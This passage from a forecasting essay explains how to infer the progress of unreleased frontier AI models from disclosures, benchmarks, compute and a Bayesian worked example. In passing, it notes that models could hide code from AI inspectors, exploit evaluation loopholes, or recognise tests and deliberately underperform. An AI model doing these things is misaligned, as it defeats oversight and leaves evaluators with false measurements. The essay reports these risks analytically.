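Every extra person with access is another target for spies and thieves. An unreleased model may be more valuable than anything on sale, and fine-tuning tools could leak information about how the company built it or help someone misuse it. Kwon and Casper add that strong protection, such as computers with no internet connection and close monitoring of staff, is expensive and slows a company down. Competition therefore discourages companies from protecting internal models properly, even before outsiders have access.

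Supporters of access reply that companies need much of this protection anyway. As more employees use powerful models, a company can't rely on trusting all of them, so it has to build tools that remain safe even when a user is untrustworthy. The reader quoted above thought the extra risk could be small if there were only a fifth as many outsiders with access as employees with access. That is plausible for a few well-vetted evaluators, but less convincing for the essay's full list, which also includes grant-makers, university laboratories and software companies.

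Acharya and Delaney, writing for AI Frontiers, want both more outside oversight of internal models and better protection against theft. Nuclear and drug regulation offer precedents for combining the two, because officials in both industries see commercial secrets without publishing them. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins. An AI regulator would also need secure premises and staff who understand the evidence, which Kwon and Casper admit are complex to set up.

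Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests using AI systems as inspectors. They would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The inspectors would run on secure computers with no outgoing connection, so that Anthropic's Claude, for example, could not pass OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic. Only their forecasts and sealed explanations for regulators would be released. If the forecast risk of a disaster rose too high, the developer would have to pause.

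Abaluck would first test these systems on things that happen more often, such as release dates and unreleased models' scores on future benchmarks. If regulators published those forecasts, outsiders could estimate the gap between internal and public models without seeing any code. Rivals would learn about the gap too, so companies might still object.

The method is unproven. On public forecasting questions, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the median member of the public and still worse than the best human forecasters. Nobody yet knows how much inside information would help. A developer, or one of its models, could also hide files from the inspectors. Abaluck proposes audits and criminal penalties for deliberate concealment by companies, but accepts that probably no one can completely stop models from hiding code.

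Results are also harder to check when evaluators don't disclose what access they had, because nobody else can tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough examination or from tests of a filtered public product. Readers commenting on the essay on equal access disagreed about whether an evaluator should reveal that it has a special version of a model. Doing so might attract hackers, or lead other groups to demand the same access from the developer.

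### What each channel could reveal

In the table, "possible" means the information could come through that channel, but no one is required to provide it. The entries for embedded evaluators are based on METR's examination of Anthropic.

| Channel | Existence | Capability | Date training ended | Internal use | Compute | Who learns, and how late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State risk summaries | Possible | Possible | Not required | Yes, as a source of risk | Not required | State officials, usually within three months; not the public |
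| State incident reports | Possible | Possible | Not required | Yes, if involved | Not required | Officials within 72 hours or 15 days; the public gets anonymised yearly data |
| State release reports | Yes | Partly, through risk results | Not required | Not required | Only that it exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Everyone, by the time of release |
| Illinois audits | Possible | Possible | Not required | Yes, through company controls | Not required | Everyone, in redacted form, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report; from 2028 |
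| EU Code of Practice | Possible | Yes, if a detailed report is due | Possible | Possible | Possible | Regulators, when a report or reassessment is due |
| Protected whistleblowers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Authorities, whenever someone comes forward |
| Company risk reports | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Everyone; 30 days after the period covered in Anthropic's August report |
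| Government tests before release | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Government, up to 30 days before other partners; the public usually at release or later |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes, approximately | Yes | Possible | Evaluators while they work; the public more than three months after the July model finished training |
| White House accord auditors | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Depends on each company's terms |

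## Indicators that separate the paths, and how to weigh them

Little of what developers must report about unreleased models becomes public, so forecasters have to judge how advanced existing models are from indirect evidence. Ten indicators are worth following, but almost every one is consistent with two or more of the four forecasts, so it helps to write down in advance what each forecast implies.

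| Indicator | Steady path | Selective exposure | Input slowdown | Paced path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the best public ECI score | About 14 points a year | Slower, unless developers withhold only certain fields | Slower | Slower once limits take effect |
| Time from end of training to release | Stable | Grows | Stable | Stable, or longer if release also needs approval |
| Jump when a restriction ends | Small | Large, if the restriction ever ends | Small | Small at first, then faster growth |
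| Public scores in cybersecurity and biology | Rise with general scores, perhaps later | Stall while general scores rise | Slow along with general scores | Slow along with general scores |
| Disclosed unreleased models | A few months ahead | Further ahead each year | Fewer points ahead than now | Close to the agreed limit |
| Research results from unreleased models | Public models soon match them | Public models take longer to match them | Rarer or more expensive | Rarer while limits hold |
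| Compute and its division | Total keeps growing | Total keeps growing, with more for research | Total grows more slowly | Total may keep growing, with less for research |
| Log-perplexity of base models | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, if anyone publishes it | Falls more slowly | Stays above the agreed limit |
| Open-weight lag | Stable | Shorter behind public models, longer behind the best existing ones | Probably shorter | Depends on whether limits cover open-weight developers |
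| Training pauses | Short and separate | Short and separate | Unnecessary, though runs may wait for chips | Long, and at several developers at once |

Slow public growth counts against the steady path, but it doesn't show which of the other three forecasts is right. A shortage of chips, money or power would slow the growth of compute. Under selective exposure, compute would keep growing and developers would give more of it to research. Compute could also keep growing under an agreed limit, because companies would go on building data centres, but they would use more of the compute to serve customers. Total compute therefore can't distinguish selective exposure from an agreed limit. The split between research and serving customers could, but companies rarely publish it.

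Public scores may also rise more suddenly after a restriction on release ends than after a limit on training ends. A developer can release a finished model overnight, and the highest public score may rise the same day. After a limit on training ends, developers still have to train new models, so progress in public scores would speed up over several months.

The open-weight lag can be misleading because researchers count it from the closed model's release. When developers hold back their best models, the measured lag shrinks even while open-weight models fall further behind the best existing model.

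### Readings in December 2026

The most detailed evidence on unreleased models is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. For a forecast of the whole field, 1.4 is the better starting point.

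METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. These findings are evidence against an input slowdown at Anthropic so far, and a forecaster who watched only compute would have missed the speedup.

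It is less clear how far ahead the unreleased models are. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) notes that on METR's chart Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, Anthropic's recent pace on its own index. dprkay takes the matching dates to mean that each unreleased model shares its pretraining with its public counterpart.

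That reading is one forum user's inference from a chart. The post gives no such gap for Model 4, which scored well enough that dprkay assumes it belongs to Anthropic's larger Mythos family. Still, the inference is a good reason not to assume that every unreleased model is far ahead of what the public can use.

OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI partly make up for the missing data on how companies divide their compute. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, more than double September's. Heavy use doesn't guarantee good results, since the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

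Revenue is an early indicator of how much compute companies will be able to buy. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it grew at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year. A rate extrapolated from a few months can easily change, and there were signs later in the year that growth had slowed.

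The fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity is the clearest sign that pretraining still produces gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would still like to see it plotted against training compute instead of dates. That chart would be especially useful for judging the effect of the input slowdown. If the improvement came mostly from more chips, a chip shortage would end it sooner than if it came from better methods.

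The evidence from mathematics is also becoming easier to examine. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, and that Google has begun announcing proofs too. A shorter proof is easier for mathematicians to study, but its length is weak evidence of the resources the original work required.

| Indicator | Who publishes it | Reading | How it can mislead |
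|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the best public ECI score | Epoch AI | 14 points a year, with data to 1 September | Records come in steps, and Epoch recalculates old scores |
| Time from end of training to release | Developers and METR | More than three months for Anthropic's July model | Very few completion dates are public |
| Jump when a restriction ends | Epoch AI | In June, 4.8 points for Anthropic but 0.8 for the overall record | One company catching up looks like a leap |
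| Public scores in cybersecurity and biology | Government institutes, Epoch AI, developers | No clear stall; few tests of what ordinary customers get | Testers often switch off the filters |
| Disclosed unreleased models | Developers and METR | Three at Anthropic, two of them perhaps only weeks ahead; at least one at OpenAI | Developers choose what to disclose |
| Research results from unreleased models | Developers, then outside mathematicians | Four major announcements from August to November | Failures and costs stay private |
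| Compute and its division | Companies and Epoch AI | OpenAI's planned spending tripled; the main data centre builders' rose by about half | Today's spending affects models a year or more later |
| Log-perplexity of base models | OpenAI | About 0.76 for the model behind the first mathematical breakthroughs | It covers one company's code |
| Open-weight lag | Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute | Four to six months in general, six to seven in cybersecurity | Open-weight models may do better on public tests than on private ones |
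| Training pauses | Developers and the press | About 25 days at OpenAI in 2026 | Companies announce restarts late, and smaller runs may continue |

Pauses of this length are too short to see in public scores, so a forecaster has to count them directly. Even if OpenAI had lost all of those 25 days, that would have set it back only about one ECI point at the trend rate, and the error in a single score is about three points.

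### Comparing restricted fields with unrestricted ones

Developers restrict AI capabilities in cybersecurity and biology more than in office work or ordinary programming, so comparing these fields can help forecasters tell why public progress has slowed. A chip shortage should slow progress in every field. If developers are only withholding dangerous skills, public cybersecurity scores should stall while general scores keep rising.

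Points on different tests aren't comparable, so it is better to express each field's progress as the number of months the same gain would have taken on that field's earlier trend. The numbers below are invented and cover one year.

| What happens | General, public | Cyber, public | Cyber, vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady path | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Developers reserve cyber skills for vetted users | 12 | 3 | 12 |
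| Developers keep whole models for their own staff | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Input slowdown or paced path | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The comparison works well in the second row, where nine months separate the two public columns, but the last two rows are identical. If a developer keeps entire models for its own research, progress slows in every field that outsiders can see, just as it would in a real slowdown. The comparison can detect the selective exposure that developers already practise openly, but a forecaster needs evidence from inside the companies to detect the more secretive kind.

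A single year of data can also mislead. Suppose a developer starts holding back new cyber capabilities for a fixed six months before releasing them. The public gets only six months' worth of progress in cybersecurity that year, then twelve months' worth each year after. Someone who looked only at the first year could mistake the fixed delay for growing secrecy, so a stall is strong evidence only if it lasts longer than any plausible delay.

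If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, the public's access to cyber capabilities will keep improving with that delay. A lasting stall in that access would therefore also require the open-weight lag to grow.

Progress in cybersecurity might slow relative to general ability for other reasons. Models improved unusually fast at cyberattacks in the spring of 2026, and slower progress after such a leap would be normal. Developers might also shift their reinforcement learning towards office work because customers pay for it. Testing the restricted version would help rule out both explanations, because under either one its cyber ability would also improve more slowly.

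The evidence is incomplete. Last spring the public GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, so public scores had not stalled by then. The restricted versions have continued to improve. GPT-6 Cyber beat its restricted predecessor by 16.4 percentage points, though on OpenAI's own test. To complete the comparison, a tester would have to run the same cyber tasks every few months on the products ordinary customers can buy, with all their filters on.

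Biology is harder to use as an indicator. Much of the relevant work happens in a laboratory, so tests are slower and more expensive, and testers have reason to keep dangerous details private. A forecaster should treat biology results as a check on the cyber result, not as a separate source of equal weight.

### A worked example with three signals

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine indicators. For each hypothesis H and piece of evidence E,

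P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H), the likelihood, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses equally likely: the steady path, selective exposure, and a real slowdown from either scarce inputs or agreed limits. She then learns that public scores are growing slowly, that someone has disclosed unreleased models that are far ahead, and that compute is still growing. All the likelihoods here are assumptions.

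| Signal | Steady path | Selective exposure | Real slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow public growth | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Disclosed models far ahead | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Continued compute growth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the three paths start out equally likely, the probability of a real slowdown after observing slow public growth is (1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6), or 57%. The thirds cancel, so later steps can omit them. Each new signal multiplies each path's running figure by the likelihood of that signal on that path.

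| Step | Steady path | Selective exposure | Real slowdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow public growth | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Divide by the sum | 4.8% | 38.1% | 57.1% | |
| Multiply by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.405 |
| Divide by the sum | 1.2% | 69.1% | 29.6% | |
| Multiply by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.224 | 0.024 | 0.252 |
| Divide by the sum | 1.6% | 88.9% | 9.5% | |

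Someone who saw only the public scores would reasonably infer a slowdown. Adding the other two signals raises the probability of selective exposure to about 89%. The disclosed models multiply the odds of selective exposure over a slowdown by 3.5 (0.7 / 0.2), and compute growth multiplies them by another 4 (0.8 / 0.2).

### When signals depend on each other

The calculation treats the three signals as independent once we know which hypothesis is true, but they may not be. If public scores rose more slowly because progress had really slowed, developers would have more reason to impress investors by describing a powerful unreleased model and announcing large chip orders. Those two signals would then be more likely under a slowdown than the table assumes.

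Suppose each of the later signals, after slow public growth, has a likelihood of 0.5 under a real slowdown instead of 0.2. The slowdown's figure becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, while selective exposure stays at 0.224 and the steady path at 0.004. The probability of selective exposure is then 0.224 / 0.378, or about 59%.

If the forecaster suspects some overlap but can't say what causes it, she can count each later signal as half a signal by taking the square root of its likelihoods. For selective exposure this gives 0.4 × √0.7 × √0.8 = 0.299, for a slowdown 0.6 × √0.2 × √0.2 = 0.12, and for the steady path 0.05 × √0.1 × √0.8 = 0.014. This is only a rule of thumb, but it is better than treating three overlapping signals as independent.

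| Assumption about the later signals | Steady path | Selective exposure | Real slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 88.9% | 9.5% |
| Each counts as half a signal | 3.3% | 69.1% | 27.7% |
| Publicity makes them likelier in a slowdown | 1.1% | 59.3% | 39.7% |
| They add nothing new | 4.8% | 38.1% | 57.1% |

Dependence between the signals can strengthen the case for selective exposure as well as weaken it. If a developer withholds a model that would have set a new record, public growth slows and the gap between unreleased and public models widens. Under selective exposure, slow public growth would then raise the probability of a large gap above 0.7. A forecaster therefore has to ask how the signals are related under each hypothesis.

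The result also depends on treating all slowdowns as one hypothesis. Continued compute growth is unlikely during an input slowdown but quite compatible with agreed limits (the paced path). If the paced path made up half the probability of a slowdown, and continued compute growth had a likelihood of 0.8 on that path, the average likelihood for a slowdown would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The probability of selective exposure would then end at 78%. Agreed limits would probably be public knowledge, so in most cases a forecaster could find out whether they exist by reading the news.

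The example describes a possible future, because public growth had not clearly slowed by autumn 2026. Under the same assumptions, the likelihood of normal public growth is 0.95 on the steady path, 0.6 under selective exposure and 0.4 in a slowdown. Compute is also still growing. The probabilities then depend on whether the disclosed models count as far ahead. If they do, the steady path gets 18%, selective exposure 79% and a slowdown 4%. If they don't, the likelihoods for that signal become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the steady path gets 77%, selective exposure 16% and a slowdown 7%.

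The conclusion depends almost entirely on how a forecaster defines "far ahead". One who counts a gap of three weeks will reach the opposite conclusion from one who requires six months. A reasonable definition would be at least 7 ECI points above the best public model from any developer, which is six months of progress at the trend rate. Neither Mythos Preview nor the two Anthropic models that dprkay compared would qualify. Model 4 and OpenAI's mathematics models have no published score on Epoch's scale, so whether they qualify is still unknown.

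### Publicity, gaming and changed benchmarks

Companies have reasons to make their unreleased models sound either more or less powerful than they are. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97.

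The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to an important threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Public statements can therefore obscure real signs of progress as well as suggest false ones.

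Enthusiasm inside a company can make progress look faster than it is. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If a number like this leaked, it could easily be reported as a sign of hidden progress.

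Gaming raises benchmark scores without a matching rise in ability, but scores can also outpace ability when no developer cheats. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most benchmarks use such tasks for the same reason, so scores can keep rising while other abilities lag. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam finds that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks, and thinks this explains why results from real work at OpenAI and Google are so much lower.

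Test scores can also mislead the testers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which would raise their scores. If a model instead recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, its developer would underestimate it, and a real advance could look like a slowdown even to people with full access.

Changes to a benchmark can shift a trend even when the models stay the same. In a table of scores from late spring, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro 157.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4, a gain of 1.6 points before rounding. In its later list of record-setting models, the same two models had 158.6 and 161.7, which nearly doubled the gain to 3.1 points. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than 2 points between the two lists, equal to about two months of progress at the trend rate. Forecasters should take the first and last scores of any comparison from the same edition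 of the index.

METR's new task suite creates a similar problem. A model may get a different time horizon on the new tasks, so joining old and new results into one line could produce a false speedup or slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that AI abilities relevant to research are "getting harder to measure". Log-perplexity avoids changes in test questions, but changes in training data could still distort the trend. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers still work on, and a larger share would improve a model's result on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code.

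The best protection against being misled is to combine indicators that different people produce for different reasons. A developer controls its announcements but not Epoch AI's methods, and neither the developer nor Epoch AI controls how many chips a supplier ships or which proofs a proof checker accepts.

### Proposed thresholds for 2027

The thresholds below are proposals, not established standards. Each is far enough from the present trend that ordinary noise should rarely push a result past it. A forecaster who adopts them should write down the exact test and edition before the date arrives.

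| By | Proposed threshold | Revise towards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | No open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Selective exposure in cybersecurity |
| 30 April 2027 | No public Anthropic model matches Model 4 on Anthropic's index | Selective exposure |
| 15 May 2027 | The main data centre builders spent less than $187 billion in the first quarter | Input slowdown, mostly from 2028 |
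| 9 June 2027 | The best public ECI score is less than 7 points above Fable 5's | Any forecast except the steady path |
| 9 June 2027 | The best public ECI score is more than 21 points above Fable 5's | Faster progress than the steady path assumes |
| 30 June 2027 | In a year, public general ability made at least 9 months of progress and public cyber ability at most 3 | Selective exposure in cybersecurity |
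| 31 December 2027 | OpenAI updates its series, and no base model has reached a log-perplexity of 0.70 | Input slowdown at OpenAI, unless an agreed limit explains it |
| Any date | Two or more leading developers stop most frontier training for 90 days together, or a binding limit on training takes effect | Paced path |

The March date is almost a year after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the cyber lag is the usual six to seven months, an open-weight model should have caught up with Mythos Preview well before then. By the end of April, Model 4 will have been finished for six to eight months. If Anthropic's other models keep coming out after three or four months, one of them should have matched Model 4 by then.

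The main data centre builders spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If spending kept growing by half each year, it would reach about $234 billion in the first quarter of 2027. Growth of only 20% would bring it to the threshold of $187 billion. Because new data centres take time to build, a fall in spending would be stronger evidence about models in 2028 than about models already in training.

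Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. At the trend rate, the best public score a year later would be 14 points above Fable 5's. The lower threshold is half that, or 7 points above. A wait of 104 days for a new record, as in early 2025, could explain a shortfall of about 4 points, and an error in one score could explain about 3 more. A shortfall of more than about 7 points would need another explanation, which the comparison between fields three weeks later would help to find.

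OpenAI expects important new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Its base models improved by about 0.09 in seven months between late 2025 and July 2026. At that pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. A deadline at the end of 2027 is therefore generous and allows for the slower improvement OpenAI expects as its models approach the lowest possible value.

New disclosures could arrive before any of these dates. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat. An estimate below 1.5 or above 2.8 would fall outside METR's confidence interval and justify a revision, if Anthropic used a similar method. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. If those evaluators publish completion dates like the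 ones METR obtained at Anthropic, forecasters will be able to compare two companies' release lags for the first time.

Forecasters also have to decide how much to revise their probabilities when a threshold is crossed. One simple proposal is to treat each crossing as three times as likely under the favoured forecast as under its main rival. Starting from even odds, one crossing would raise the probability of the favoured forecast to 75%, and two independent crossings would raise it to 90%. Several crossings with the same cause should count only once. The March and June cybersecurity tests, for example, both depend on what open-weight models can do, because those models are part of what the public can use.

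If a publisher stops releasing a series, forecasters shouldn't substitute its last value for the missing ones. Selective exposure makes silence more likely, because a company with a growing lead has more to hide. But a company may also stop publishing because its lawyers object or its results are disappointing. So silence should move a forecast much less than a crossed threshold does, and should widen the range of dates the forecaster considers plausible.
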